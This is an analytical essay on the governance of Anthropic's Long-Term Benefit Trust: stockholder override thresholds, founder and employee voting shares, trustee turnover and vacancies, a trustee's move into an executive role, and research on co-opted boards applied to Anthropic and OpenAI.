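| Other voting preferred stock | Majority | 75% |

The final phase-in date is when the Trust could first elect a majority of the board. Stein-Perlman puts it in November 2024, so the higher thresholds would have applied from November 2025. Even if the phase-in date was as late as July 2025, the higher thresholds applied before the listing.

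With the separate votes, an override could need considerably less than 85% of the total vote. Suppose the founders held 30% of the votes, the Series A investors 10% and later investors 60%. Three-quarters of the founders' votes, half of the Series A votes and three-quarters of the rest come to 72.5% of the total. Under the earlier rule, just over 50% could have been enough. In this example, though, the investors could not have overridden the Trust if the founders had all opposed it, because the founders would have blocked their own group's vote and held more than the 15% needed to defeat a single combined vote.

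Stein-Perlman also found that changing the Trust's rights in the charter required the agreement of at least 75% of the board. On a five-member board with three directors chosen by the Trust, four had to agree, including at least two of the Trust's choices. On a full board of seven, six would have to agree, including at least three of the four Class T directors. The rule gave the Trust no protection in the summer of 2024, when the board had four members and the three other than Jay Kreps, the Trust's only choice, were enough to reach 75%.

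Morley and colleagues don't mention board approval when they describe the override. Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic's own 2023 description of the override might cover the trust agreement as well as the charter. Changing the agreement may not have required the board's approval. If so, stockholders could have installed their own trustees by rewriting the agreement, without changing the charter. The new trustees would have held the same Class T share with all its powers.

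Stein-Perlman tentatively read another part of the charter to mean that the Class T stock lasted until its holder chose to convert it, and that Anthropic could not disempower the holder in the meantime. He thought this reading sounded crazy and that he had probably misunderstood something. Even if he was right, the clause protected whoever held the stock, so it would not help a trustee whom stockholders had replaced.

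### The argument that the Trust was powerless

Before he saw the charter, Stein-Perlman argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that the Trust might be unable to do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic had said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could overrule the trustees, but not how large. If a few profit-minded investors could form that supermajority, the trustees might avoid seriously resisting them, knowing they might lose their powers if they did. The investors would then never need to call a vote. Nobody has used the override, but that is poor evidence that it has no effect.

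He also argued that Anthropic could have published a single percentage with almost no harm to itself, and he inferred from its secrecy that the details would probably look bad. His complaint was that outsiders couldn't tell how much power stockholders had. He did not want the Trust to be as powerful as possible, and he accepted that somebody else might need power over it if it collapsed or did something illegitimate.

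One reader replied that few boards are very effective, especially in extreme cases, and that it is hard to judge them from outside. He thought people should expect the Trust to be mediocre until they see substantial evidence otherwise. Another reader distinguished a body that is ineffective by design from one that fails in practice. Publishing the trust agreement could show whether the Trust is ineffective by design, but not whether it would fail in practice. OpenAI's directors had the legal votes to remove Sam Altman as CEO in November 2023, but he returned within days.

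The argument from secrecy was the weakest part of the case. Companies often keep contracts private out of habit or on legal advice, and Stein-Perlman found no major problem in the charter when he read it. In a later comment under *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, he tentatively called the thresholds "super reasonable", though he couldn't work out who held how many votes because he couldn't tell which investors held Series C shares with votes and which held those without.

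He had also worried that Amazon and Google might supply many of the votes for a supermajority. The charter excluded non-voting preferred stock from every count, so the two companies had no influence through any stock of that kind. According to thezvi, both have held Class N shares since the listing, which normally carry no vote.

These disclosures answer the argument's points about the charter but not its point about the trust agreement, which was still unpublished in October 2026. A commenter also noted that it was unclear how stockholders would call a vote on the Trust. That could matter a lot in practice, because a right to vote is of little use to stockholders if only the board can call one.

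Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, think the override is a strength. They call it a "kill switch" that investors could use to end the Trust and remove the directors it had appointed (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Fried expects trustees to back off if investors strongly object and considers this desirable, while Stein-Perlman feared almost exactly that outcome.

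Fried's reason goes beyond protecting investors, as he thinks overseers whom nobody can restrain may provoke a reaction that destroys their own mission. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's independent directors tried to stop sales by the brand's Israeli licensee, but Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights the next year and later spun off its ice-cream businesses. An agreed override might have led both sides to compromise before the dispute became so damaging.

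The case supports the claim that an owner will look for another way around overseers it cannot remove, but it doesn't show that an override serves the mission. Investors are most likely to want to override the trustees when the trustees are about to block something dangerous and very profitable, which is the situation the Trust exists for. If trustees always backed down then, they would be useful only in disputes that investors don't care much about.

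### Who may sue to enforce the Trust

The company and certain groups of long-standing stockholders may sue to enforce the trust agreement. Stein-Perlman first thought this sounded like an easy way to subvert the Trust. Someone independent of Anthropic later told him that such provisions are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break the rules. He had not verified this and remained somewhat suspicious, but the explanation is consistent with the Trust being a purpose trust, which has no beneficiaries who could sue to enforce it.

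Stockholders with enough votes could override the trustees because they disliked a decision, but to win a lawsuit they would have to show a breach, such as appointing a fellow trustee without consulting the chief executive or electing a director in return for a favour. Delaware's Court of Chancery can remove a trustee for a serious breach of trust.

A breach is harder to distinguish from an unpopular decision for this Trust than for most, because its purpose is to ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances stockholders' financial interests against the company's mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. If the trustees replaced a director who had voted to release a model the trustees considered dangerous, and the share price fell, stockholders could argue that the trustees had ignored their financial interests. A court would probably be reluctant to second-guess an honest and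 reasoned judgment, but the trustees would have to spend time and money defending it.

The requirement to have held shares for some time should keep out investors who buy a stake only to sue, but the remaining enforcers still have similar interests. The company or its stockholders have a reason to act if the trustees push too hard against profitable decisions, but the company has no complaint if the trustees never question management, and stockholders may be happy with that. Members of the public, who would lose most from such neglect, have no right to enforce the agreement.

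If Anthropic had set up a charitable trust, a state's attorney general could normally enforce it. The commenter who asked how stockholders would call a vote also asked why Anthropic had not done this and whether the Trust would have qualified as charitable. It might not have, because its purpose includes stockholders' financial interests.

Since Anthropic's listing, outsiders have had one limited way to sue. Delaware law lets shareholders who own at least 2% of a listed public benefit corporation, or $2 million of its shares if that is less, sue directors for failing to balance the company's obligations. A safety group with enough money could buy that stake. But the rule covers only Anthropic's directors, not the trustees, and the law strongly protects directors who made an informed and disinterested decision.

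### The founders' share

Founder LLC holds the single Class F share, which has 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Libnanews, citing the final prospectus, reports that the share has no fixed number of votes. Anthropic resets the number for each vote, on the date that determines who can vote.

If the Class A shares have A votes and the Class F share has F, then F must equal 50.1% of A + F. Solving for F gives

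F = (0.501 / 0.499) × A ≈ 1.004 × A

The founders' share therefore has about 10.04 billion votes when Class A stock has 10 billion. If Anthropic issues another 2 billion Class A shares, the founders' share will have about 12.05 billion votes. Investors cannot dilute its voting power by buying new stock, and the founders do not lose that power by selling their own stock.

Many small investors never vote, which gives the founders' share even more weight. If Class A holders cast only 8 billion of their 10 billion votes, the founders' share provides about 56% of all votes cast.

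Each of the seven members of Founder LLC has one vote on how to use it. A majority normally decides, so any four members can control the result, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Some decisions need more than a majority. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 but is not a member and has no say.

The number of founders who must agree falls as founders leave. If a simple majority of the continuing founders decides, four must agree when six remain, three when five or four remain, and two when three remain. The share keeps its full 50.1% of the vote however many founders remain, so two people could eventually decide every ordinary stockholder vote.

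If the founders have no majority, the Class F share generally follows the split of the Class A votes cast, provided there is a quorum. Suppose three founders support a merger, three oppose it and the seventh abstains. If 60% of the Class A votes go against the merger, 60% of the Class F votes do too, and the public shareholders have effectively blocked it.

The founders also have votes through their personal Class A shares, which are separate from the Class F share. Figures in Financial Express put these personal shares at about 1.6% of the total voting power per founder after the offering, or about 11.2% for all seven, which is roughly 22% of the Class A votes. The founders do not have to vote these shares the way Founder LLC votes, so three who lost the internal vote could vote theirs against the other four. This wouldn't change the result, because the Class F share already has a majority.

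The arrangement protects the founders from outside investors. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that the arrangement could hinder an unwanted merger, a tender offer or an attempt to remove directors. The company also warned that the interests of the Trust, Founder LLC and the individual founders might differ from those of other shareholders.

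This protects the mission only while most founders remain committed to it. There is some reason to expect they will. The Straits Times reports that the seven have stayed together for more than five years and have promised to give away 80% of their equity. But they also run the company and want it to succeed, and public shareholders who thought the founders had become reckless could not outvote them. The Trust could still act through the directors it elects, so it matters whether the founders can change the Trust.

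### Whether founders and employees can overrule the Trust

Zvi Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. The employees would vote through Class E shares, which Anthropic created for staff other than the co-founders. NDTV Profit reports that these shares have no economic rights and carry votes only on limited matters. According to Mowshowitz, they are distributed almost entirely in proportion to the shares employees have pledged to charity, and Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026.

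His reading cannot apply to the Trust's ordinary decisions. Only the Trust votes on the Class T seats, so founders and employees could not vote down a director the trustees chose, even if they all objected. They could overrule the Trust only by changing its rights, replacing the trustees, or transferring or cancelling the Class T share.

His reading is plausible on those matters. The founders already win any vote that needs only a simple majority of the general votes, so the employees' Class E shares can change the result only where the charter requires a larger majority or a separate vote by class. Changes to the Trust are a likely example, since the earlier charter required a supermajority for them.

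Mowshowitz's summary does not give the threshold. The old rules cannot have carried over unchanged, because they relied on separate votes by holders of preferred stock, and Anthropic's five present classes are all common stock. The table shows how many votes the founders would need from other shareholders under four possible thresholds. The founders start with 61.3% of the general votes, including their personal shares. The table assumes that everyone votes and excludes Class E.

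| Threshold | Further votes the founders need | Share of all other votes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | None | None |
| Two-thirds | 5.4 points | 14% |
| 75% | 13.7 points | 35% |
| 85% | 23.7 points | 61% |

With a 75% threshold, the founders could probably get enough votes from employees and friendly investors. With an 85% threshold, they would need most of the remaining votes, so institutional investors would have real influence. A separate vote of the Class E shares would instead give the employees a veto, regardless of how the public shareholders voted.

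The board may be another obstacle, because Delaware law requires it to propose a charter amendment before stockholders can vote on one. The three directors elected with the founders' votes would need at least one Class T director to join them, most likely the one whose appointment requires the nominating committee's consent. If the listing left the old 75% rule in place, they would need three of the four Class T directors. The trustees might be able to replace some Class T directors before the board voted.

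Delaware law normally gives a class of shares its own vote on an amendment that would harm its rights. Under that rule, the trustees could refuse to approve a charter amendment that stripped the Class T share of its powers. As in 2024, rewriting the trust agreement looks like the easier way to get around the trustees, because new trustees installed by the founders and employees could approve an amendment that the old ones had refused.

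If Mowshowitz is right, the design has an advantage, because employees could save the mission if a faction or an outside interest took over the Trust. Employees who have pledged their shares to charity have less to gain from a high share price than other investors do, and the founders would not be able to end the Trust on their own.

Anthropic's employees are much less likely to help the Trust against management. An employee's salary and promotion depend on the executives, and she may have joined because she admired them. OpenAI's staff had no votes in 2023, so they had to threaten to resign to get their chief executive back. Under this reading of Anthropic's rules, its staff could join the founders in a vote to overrule the trustees.

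Public shareholders seem to have lost most of what Fried valued in the old override, the kill switch he described in June 2026 as a power of investors. If votes on the Trust now count the Class F share, all Class A holders together have at most 49.9% of the vote, and those other than the founders have about 38.7%. In that case, the non-founders cannot override the trustees without the founders unless the new charter gives them a separate vote.

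### How the founders' share expires

The Class F share ends if too few founders remain. The steps are:

1. The number of eligible founders falls below three and stays there for 90 consecutive days.
2. A further period of 450 days begins.
3. At the end of that period, Anthropic takes back the share without paying for it.
4. The board divides into three groups with three-year terms.

The process takes at least 540 days, or almost 18 months, after the fifth founder has left. "Consecutive" presumably means that the 90 days start again if the number returns to three, so a founder who came back on day 89 could stop the process. The rules on who counts as eligible could matter as much as the number, because a founder who gives up daily work but remains eligible would keep the share in existence.

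The 450 days give shareholders, staff and the Trust time to prepare for a different balance of power, but they also give the remaining founders more time in control. Delaware companies are supposed to hold an annual meeting at least every 13 months, so the founders' share would probably carry votes in at least one more election of directors. If only one founder remained, that person might direct all the share's votes alone, unless Founder LLC's rules prevent it.

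If each founder independently has a 5% chance of leaving in any year, the fifth departure comes after about 21 years on average, or about ten years if the chance is 10%. Their decisions may not be independent, since a serious quarrel could drive out several at once. Other events, including the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end the share.

thezvi adds that the Class E shares expire with it. Public shareholders then elect the three directors whom the founders used to control and decide other general questions. The Trust keeps its own seats, because its right to appoint directors doesn't depend on the founders' share. Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic at that point. This is a little strong, since the trustees would still not manage the company and would still need the nominating committee's consent for one seat unless that rule expired too. But no other single holder would have comparable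 influence.

### The staggered board and the Class T directors

The three groups will be similar in size, according to the Reuters report carried by KSL. Reuters mentions no exemption for the Class T directors, which suggests that all seven directors would be split into groups of three, two and two. But the description would also fit a split of only the three directors elected by the other shareholders, with one in each group. Delaware law lets a charter set separate terms for directors elected by a particular class of shares, so the answer depends on the charter's wording.

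If the division includes the Class T directors, and the trustees cannot remove them without cause, the Trust would need three annual elections to replace all four. This would slow the Trust just as it became the most powerful body left. It would also protect a Class T director who had sided with management, as well as one resisting pressure from captured trustees.

If the board's division into staggered classes leaves out the Class T directors, it mostly restrains public shareholders. They could normally replace only one of their three directors each year, so replacing two would take two elections. Even a buyer of every Class A share could not elect a majority of the board while the Trust kept its four seats. A staggered board would therefore add little protection against a takeover unless the Class T share no longer existed.

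### If the Class T share goes

Anthropic prepared for that possibility too, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", according to the filing, which KSL quotes. If the Class T stock passes to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. This protection is limited, because the new holder could elect directors with a very different idea of what those provisions required.

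The effect of cancelling the share would depend on whether the founders still had theirs. The table is based on the assumption that the Trust's four seats would pass to the shareholders who elect the other three, which is the natural result if no separate class has a right to fill them.

| | Founders' share still exists | Founders' share has expired |
|---|---|---|
| **Class T share still exists** | Trust elects four directors, founders control three seats | Trust elects four directors, public shareholders elect three |
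| **Class T share has gone** | Founders control all seven seats | Public shareholders elect all seven |

The founders would gain most from ending the Trust while they still have the Class F share, because they would go from controlling three seats to all seven. If Mowshowitz is right, they would also supply most of the votes needed to end it. The 2024 charter excluded the Trust's own votes when stockholders decided on changes to the Trust. Excluding the Class F share in the same way would remove a similar conflict of interest and give other shareholders a say in whether the founders lose their main overseer.

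If both shares are gone, the staggered board becomes a serious defence, because a hostile buyer would need two annual meetings to win a majority. The delay would give the sitting directors at least a year to find another buyer or persuade shareholders to keep them.

After that, the mission would depend mainly on the purpose stated in the charter, which Anthropic has already reworded once. Willison (2026) found, in charters Stein-Perlman had shared, that the 2021 version referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. That change was modest, but unless the charter requires a larger majority, a new board and shareholders with just over half of the votes could make a much bigger one.

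## Who has left, why, and how long seats stayed empty

Nine people have served as trustees of Anthropic's Trust since 2023, and five had left by the end of October 2026. Anthropic has never reported a stockholder vote to override the Trust.

| Trustee | Joined | Left | Reason given | Next post | Months served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | 2023 | December 2023 | Possible conflicts of interest | Stayed at RAND | 3 |
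| Paul Christiano | 2023 | By April 2024 | New job | US AI Safety Institute | 7 |
| Kanika Bahl | 2023 | January 2026 | End of term | Stayed at Evidence Action | 28 |
| Zach Robinson | 2023 | January 2026 | End of term | Stayed at the Centre for Effective Altruism | 28 |
| Neil Buddy Shah | 2023 | Still serving | | | 38 |
| Richard Fontaine | June 2025 | Still serving | | | 17 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | 21 January 2026 | August 2026 | New job | Anthropic's chief global affairs officer | 7 |
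| Ben Bernanke | 9 July 2026 | Still serving | | | 4 |
| Christopher Stubbs | 21 October 2026 | Still serving | | | 1 |

The last column counts the month-ends on which each person was a trustee, from September 2023, when Anthropic announced the Trust, to October 2026. The five founding trustees may have taken office a few months earlier, so their counts could be slightly low.

Outsiders learned of the first departures late. Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to a note Anthropic added to its 2023 announcement. In the spring of 2024, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* inferred from a press article about Christiano's exit that the other four trustees were still in place. It then corrected this and complained that Anthropic hadn't made Matheny's departure better known.

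Anthropic announced the next two departures, those of Bahl and Robinson, on the day Cuéllar replaced them both. They had "concluded their terms", according to Anthropic (2026), and both praised the company's leaders as they left. The January date is a little odd, because one-year terms that began with the September 2023 announcement would end each September. Perhaps the terms began on another date, or the two stayed on while the Trust looked for a successor. It is unclear from the announcement whether they wanted another term.

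The five who left had served 15 months on average, but that figure ignores the people who stayed. A better estimate divides everyone's service by the number of departures:

133 months ÷ 5 departures ≈ 27 months, or 2.2 years

If trustees keep leaving at this rate, a new one can expect to serve a little over two years. Five departures is a small sample, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from one to seven years. Even seven years is less than the ten-year average that a 90% chance of renewal each year would produce. So far the Trust has had trouble keeping trustees other than Shah, who has served throughout.

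### How long the Trust's seats stayed empty

The Trust is meant to have five trustees. Over 38 month-ends that makes 5 × 38 = 190 seat-months, of which trustees filled 133. The other 57 were vacant, so

57 ÷ 190 = 30%

The starting date has little effect on the vacancy rate, which falls to 27% if all five founding trustees were in office from May 2023, when Anthropic created the Class T stock.

Trustees don't hold numbered seats, so the table below assumes that each newcomer filled the seat that had been empty longest. Matching newcomers to seats differently would change the individual figures but not the total of 57 months.

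| Seat left by | Filled by | Months empty |
|---|---|---|
| Matheny, December 2023 | Fontaine, June 2025 | 18 |
| Christiano, April 2024 | Cuéllar, January 2026 | 21 |
| Bahl or Robinson, January 2026 | Bernanke, July 2026 | 6 |
| Bahl or Robinson, January 2026 | Stubbs, October 2026 | 9 |
| Cuéllar, August 2026 | Nobody by the end of October | 3 so far |

A search of a few months is reasonable for a post that requires expertise, independence and no financial stake. Vacancies of 18 and 21 months are harder to explain, because Anthropic's board found all five original trustees in about a year, starting from scratch. The trustees have filled seats faster since January 2026, though more people have also left. When Bernanke joined in July, NDTV Profit reported that Anthropic planned to add one more trustee, which would have filled the Trust. But Cuéllar left before Stubbs joined in October, so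 the Trust was still one trustee short.

The Trust had all five members at only the first three of the 38 month-ends. It had four members at 13 month-ends and three members at the remaining 22.

These vacancies left the Trust with three members each time one of its choices joined Anthropic's board, from Jay Kreps in May 2024 to Vas Narasimhan in April 2026. If a simple majority decides, two trustees could have chosen each director the Trust has elected (counting Chris Liddell, whom it probably elected). But the trustees may have agreed on some of these candidates earlier, when the Trust had more members. Christiano, for example, could have taken part in the search that led to Kreps.

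Vacancies also leave fewer people to react when the company does something unusual. According to loops, Anthropic must notify the Trust in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. The Trust can then presumably respond through its directors. With two seats empty, three people with other jobs have to interpret the notice and decide whether to act.

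### From trustee to Anthropic executive

Cuéllar is the only trustee known to have gone to work for Anthropic. When he joined the Trust, he was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank. He had been a justice of California's Supreme Court, served in three presidential administrations and helped lead a California working group on frontier AI models. According to Anthropic, he planned to leave Carnegie in July 2026 and return to Stanford to run a research centre and a scholarship programme.

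The company still listed him as a trustee when it announced Bernanke's appointment on 9 July. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that he left the Trust in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

Cuéllar's Stanford plans suggest that in January neither he nor the company expected him to take the job, so a prearranged deal is unlikely. But that also means the idea probably came up while he was a trustee, when it could have affected his decisions. In those months the Trust elected Narasimhan, and probably Liddell, to the company's board. It also chose Bernanke and left a board seat empty. For most of that time Cuéllar was one of three trustees.

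Suppose a trustee is deciding whether to replace a director who always sides with management, and she has heard that the company is looking for a senior executive with her background. If she replaces him, the chief executive may lose interest in hiring her, a risk she avoids by keeping him. This can affect her vote even if nobody has promised her anything, and she may not notice that it does.

The rule against a financial stake does little about a trustee who expects to become an executive at a technology company. Executives there normally get stock, so she has a reason to care about the share price before she owns any shares. Anthropic said in July that trustees are paid only for their time and service, but that statement covers only current trustees.

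The move could also affect the trustees who remain. They have seen that a colleague on good terms with management can move into a senior job at one of the world's most valuable companies. Cuéllar presumably knows what the trustees said in private about Anthropic's executives, its directors and possible candidates. A duty of confidentiality may stop him from repeating it, but he will still know it when he advises the chief executive. The Trust has to consult the company about new trustees, so he might even influence the company's view of his own successor.

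One innocent explanation is that Anthropic clearly needed someone like him. NDTV Profit reported in July that the company had temporarily withdrawn its Mythos and Fable models in June, in a dispute with the Trump administration over cybersecurity, and that it was also in a legal fight with the Pentagon. A former judge who knows both Washington and foreign governments was a sensible hire in that situation. He also gave up his seat on the Trust, so he did not supervise the company while working for it. Nothing public suggests that he voted differently because of the job.

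Still, a body that is supposed to be independent shouldn't have to rely on outsiders believing the innocent account. The usual remedy is a *cooling-off rule*, which makes people wait a fixed period after leaving an oversight post before working for the organisation they oversaw. Under a one-year rule, Cuéllar could not have joined Anthropic until August 2027, and the company would probably have hired someone else.

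Anthropic has published no such rule for trustees. A Wall Street Journal article, which the Swiss magazine Bilanz ran in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), describes the Trust's provisions as undisclosed, so the unpublished trust agreement could contain one. But Cuéllar was a trustee on 9 July and had left to join the company by the end of August, so any such rule either doesn't cover jobs at Anthropic, lasts only a few weeks or allows exceptions.

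A long ban would make it harder for the Trust to fill its seats, which it already struggles to do, because some good candidates would refuse to rule out a later job at Anthropic. A lighter rule would require a trustee to tell the others as soon as job talks begin, and to abstain from choosing directors or trustees from then on. This would work fairly well with five trustees. With three, it would leave two people to make those choices, and they would have to agree on every one.

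### Whether the Trust has moved away from AI safety

Critics say the Trust has lost its AI safety specialists and replaced them with people from national security and public administration. The table groups the trustees by main career field at each point when the mix changed.

| Date | AI safety | Charities and global health | National security | Law, economics and science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
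| September 2023 | Christiano, Matheny | Bahl, Robinson, Shah | None | None |
| April 2024 | None | Bahl, Robinson, Shah | None | None |
| June 2025 | None | Bahl, Robinson, Shah | Fontaine | None |
| January 2026 | None | Shah | Fontaine | Cuéllar |
| October 2026 | None | Shah | Fontaine | Bernanke, Stubbs |

The first half of the criticism is correct. The Trust has had no specialist in AI safety since Christiano left, which covers 31 of the 38 month-ends, and it elected all its directors in that period. In 2024 *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* called it possibly "quite concerning" that both safety experts had left while the Trust was putting people from other fields on the board. The Trust has since added four trustees, none of whom specializes in AI safety.

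Matheny is in the first column because critics count him as a safety expert, but he could just as easily be listed under national security. He once ran the research agency of the American intelligence services, and RAND does a lot of defence research. The Trust also had a 14-month period between AI safety and national security when its only members were three people who ran charities.

All four trustees chosen since 2023 have worked for the US government or advised it. Fontaine worked at the National Security Council, in the State Department and in Congress, according to Anthropic. Cuéllar and Bernanke held high public office. Kahn mentions that Stubbs, a physicist, belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government on defence and technology.

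Anthropic explained the appointments of both Fontaine and Cuéllar by saying that advanced AI will affect much more than technology and business. That is a good reason to include a diplomat or an economist among five trustees, but it doesn't justify having no trustee who can judge a safety test. Anthropic itself still lists AI safety first among the fields the trustees should cover.

Another explanation is that people respected in Washington are useful to a company that needs the government's goodwill. Fontaine's appointment is weak evidence for this, because it came in June 2025, a year before the dispute over Mythos and Fable. But Dario Amodei connected the appointment with his long-held belief that democracies must keep their lead in AI, and Fontaine said he had spoken with both Amodeis before joining. The trustees and the company at least seem to have wanted the same kind of person.

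A third possibility is that the Trust looked for safety specialists and couldn't get them. Most people who know the subject well enough work for an AI company, advise a government on AI or hold shares in the industry. The Trust doesn't publish its shortlists, so outsiders can't tell whether this happened. The trustees could easily answer the criticism by appointing a specialist to the open fifth seat. If they choose another former official, the difficulty of recruiting will be a less convincing excuse than it was in 2024.

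### Jay Kreps and the lost majority

Two directors have left Anthropic's board since the Trust began. Luke Muehlhauser stepped down in May 2024 to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker. Kreps, the first director the Trust elected, left on 22 May 2026 after two years.

loops presumes that Kreps had a conflict of interest. This is plausible for someone who ran a data company, since Anthropic sells to, buys from or competes with much of the software industry, but it remains a guess.

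His departure ended the Trust's board majority after 38 days. Kingston counted three directors on each side afterwards and answered "Kinda" to the question of whether the Trust really elected a majority, as Anthropic had promised.

The seat was still empty on 7 October, 138 days later, and loops thought the trustees "should really get on filling" it. The trustees were short-handed for most of this time. They had three members in May and June and again from August until Stubbs arrived, so they were looking for one or two new trustees while they also had to find a director.

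The Trust may also have lost some control by waiting. loops's account of the charter in force in early October mentions no outside consent for any of the Trust's four board seats. The rules Anthropic drew up for its listing require the board's nominating committee to approve whoever fills one of them. If that seat is the empty one, the trustees could have filled it alone in the summer but would need the committee's approval under the new rules.

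### Departures from OpenAI's boards

OpenAI's board has been much more stable since the upheaval of November 2023. Of the ten people who had joined or stayed on the nonprofit's board by January 2025, eight were still there in October 2026. The other two left for very different reasons.

Fidji Simo, an OpenAI director since March 2024, moved from supervising management to joining it, as Cuéllar did. OpenAI announced in May 2025 that she would become its chief executive of applications, and she was no longer a director by the restructuring that October.

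Cuéllar's case is more worrying than Simo's. Anthropic says the Trust is wholly separate from management, and he was one of three or four trustees. Simo was one of ten directors, and companies often hire their own directors as executives. Her board also included the chief executive, so it never claimed to be wholly separate from management. But OpenAI's independent directors have the same incentive, because they can hope for a senior job from the chief executive they may have to dismiss.

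Larry Summers resigned from OpenAI's board on 19 November 2025, after Congress released emails showing how long he had stayed in touch with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The emails had nothing to do with OpenAI. The Foundation didn't add another director for eight months, until July 2026, but this wasn't a vacancy in the same sense, because OpenAI hasn't published a fixed number of seats.

Microsoft also gave up its non-voting observer seat in July 2024, while competition regulators were examining its relationship with OpenAI. The seat had been a source of information for Microsoft.

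Anthropic's trustees had one departure for every 2.2 years of combined service. By the same method, the OpenAI nonprofit's directors had one for about every 11 years of combined service between March 2024 and September 2026, assuming that Simo left the board in August 2025 (a few months either way make little difference). The OpenAI figure is very rough because it is based on only two departures, but the gap is large. Expiring terms explain only part of the gap, because even without Bahl's and Robinson's departures, the Trust would have had one for every 3.7 years of service.

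### What drives turnover in practice

Leaving aside November 2023, nine trustees and directors have left the two companies' governing bodies.

| Cause | Trustees | Directors |
|---|---|---|
| Job at the company they oversaw | Cuéllar | Simo |
| Job elsewhere | Christiano | None |
| Conflict of interest | Matheny | Kreps (presumed) |
| Demands of an existing job | None | Muehlhauser |
| End of a term | Bahl, Robinson | None |
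| Scandal | None | Summers |

Six of the nine left because of other work, either a new job or one they already had. The reasons for leaving can overlap, since Christiano could hardly have evaluated Anthropic's models for the government while he was a trustee. Only two people left at the end of a term, and none is publicly known to have lost a vote, though some may have. "Concluded their terms" could politely describe two trustees whose colleagues had declined to renew them, but Bahl's and Robinson's warm parting statements make this less likely.

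So the formal rules on terms have had little to do with who left. Longer terms wouldn't have kept Matheny, Christiano or Cuéllar, who all left within a year of joining. A six-year term limit wouldn't yet have affected anyone, including Shah.

This kind of turnover also tends to remove trustees with AI expertise. Matheny and Christiano knew the most about AI risk, and that knowledge led to a conflict or a job offer. Cuéllar had worked on frontier AI policy, and Anthropic hired him. Shah, who runs a global health charity and is unlikely to face a conflict over AI policy, has outlasted every other founding trustee. If the Trust fills its fifth seat with an AI safety specialist, other employers will probably want to hire that person too.

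## What other boards and foundations show about tenure and turnover

Five departures from Anthropic's Trust and two from OpenAI's rebuilt board are too few to show how length of service affects oversight. Researchers have far more data on ordinary listed companies, though these pursue profit and answer to shareholders. Companies owned by foundations are a closer comparison, but there are fewer of them.

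### Directors who arrive after the chief executive

Chief executives usually have some say in who joins the board that supervises them. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, tested whether this weakens the supervision. They call a director co-opted if she joined after the chief executive took office, even if she counts as independent under the usual rules. The measure for a whole board is

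Co-option = co-opted directors ÷ all directors

The sample covers large and medium-sized American companies, and some smaller ones, from 1996 to 2010. The average board had just under ten members, of whom 47% were co-opted. That share varied widely between boards, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points.

The study's main test was whether boards dismissed chief executives for poor results, measured by the company's stock return over the past year minus the market's. Dismissals normally become more likely after a bad year. The strength of that link was 1.33 on a board with average co-option, 0.48 on a board one standard deviation above average (about 79% co-opted) and 0.09 on a fully co-opted board. Chief executives with more co-opted boards also earned more, though their pay did not depend more closely on performance, and their companies spent more on physical assets.

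The proportion of formally independent directors explained very little of this. Independent directors who joined after the chief executive were associated with weak monitoring, and those who joined earlier with strong monitoring.

Something else might have caused both the co-option and the weak monitoring. To check, Coles and colleagues used a 2002 change in stock exchange rules that required most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short had to add new directors, which raised their co-option for a reason unrelated to recent performance. The results mostly held up.

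The study has a weakness in how it identifies dismissals. Because companies often describe a dismissal as a voluntary departure, the study counts every chief executive who left before age 60 as dismissed, and nobody who left later. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both in their early forties, so either would count as dismissed even if he chose to leave to start another company.

The study shows that dismissals by co-opted boards depend less on company results, not that these boards dismiss fewer people overall. When a company's return matched the market's, higher co-option was associated with more departures before age 60. This may partly reflect timing, since co-option builds up over a chief executive's tenure and departures come at the end of it.

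### The measure applied to OpenAI Group and Anthropic

The table shows the measure for OpenAI Group's nine directors and for the six Anthropic directors Financial Express lists from the draft prospectus. Neither chief executive counts as co-opted. Each OpenAI Group director's start date is the date they joined the nonprofit's board, which oversaw the business before OpenAI Group took its present form. Daniela Amodei is assumed to have been an Anthropic director from the start.

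| Board | Directors counted as co-opted | Number | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group | Joined after Altman first became chief executive in 2019 | 7 of 9 | 78% |
| OpenAI Group | Joined after he returned in November 2023 | 6 of 9 | 67% |
| OpenAI Group | Joined after he was back on the board and could vote | 4 of 9 | 44% |
| Anthropic | Joined after Dario Amodei became chief executive in 2021 | 4 of 6 | 67% |
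| Anthropic | As above, without the Trust's choices | 1 of 6 | 17% |

The first row follows the original definition most closely. By its count, Adam D'Angelo, who joined in 2018, is the only independent director who was there before Altman. He makes up 11% of the board, against an average of 34% in the study. Co-option of 78% is also almost exactly the level at which Coles and colleagues found the link between results and dismissals to be nearly two-thirds weaker.

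Although the lowest figure for OpenAI Group, 44%, looks average, it probably understates Altman's influence, because the directors who joined before he regained his vote still knew that his return had opened seats for them.

The study also includes a version of the measure that weights each director by time served, because newcomers may have less influence. By this version, a little over half of OpenAI Group's board is co-opted, counting Altman's service from his return to the board in March 2024. D'Angelo accounts for more than a third of the directors' combined service, and both versions will rise sharply when he leaves.

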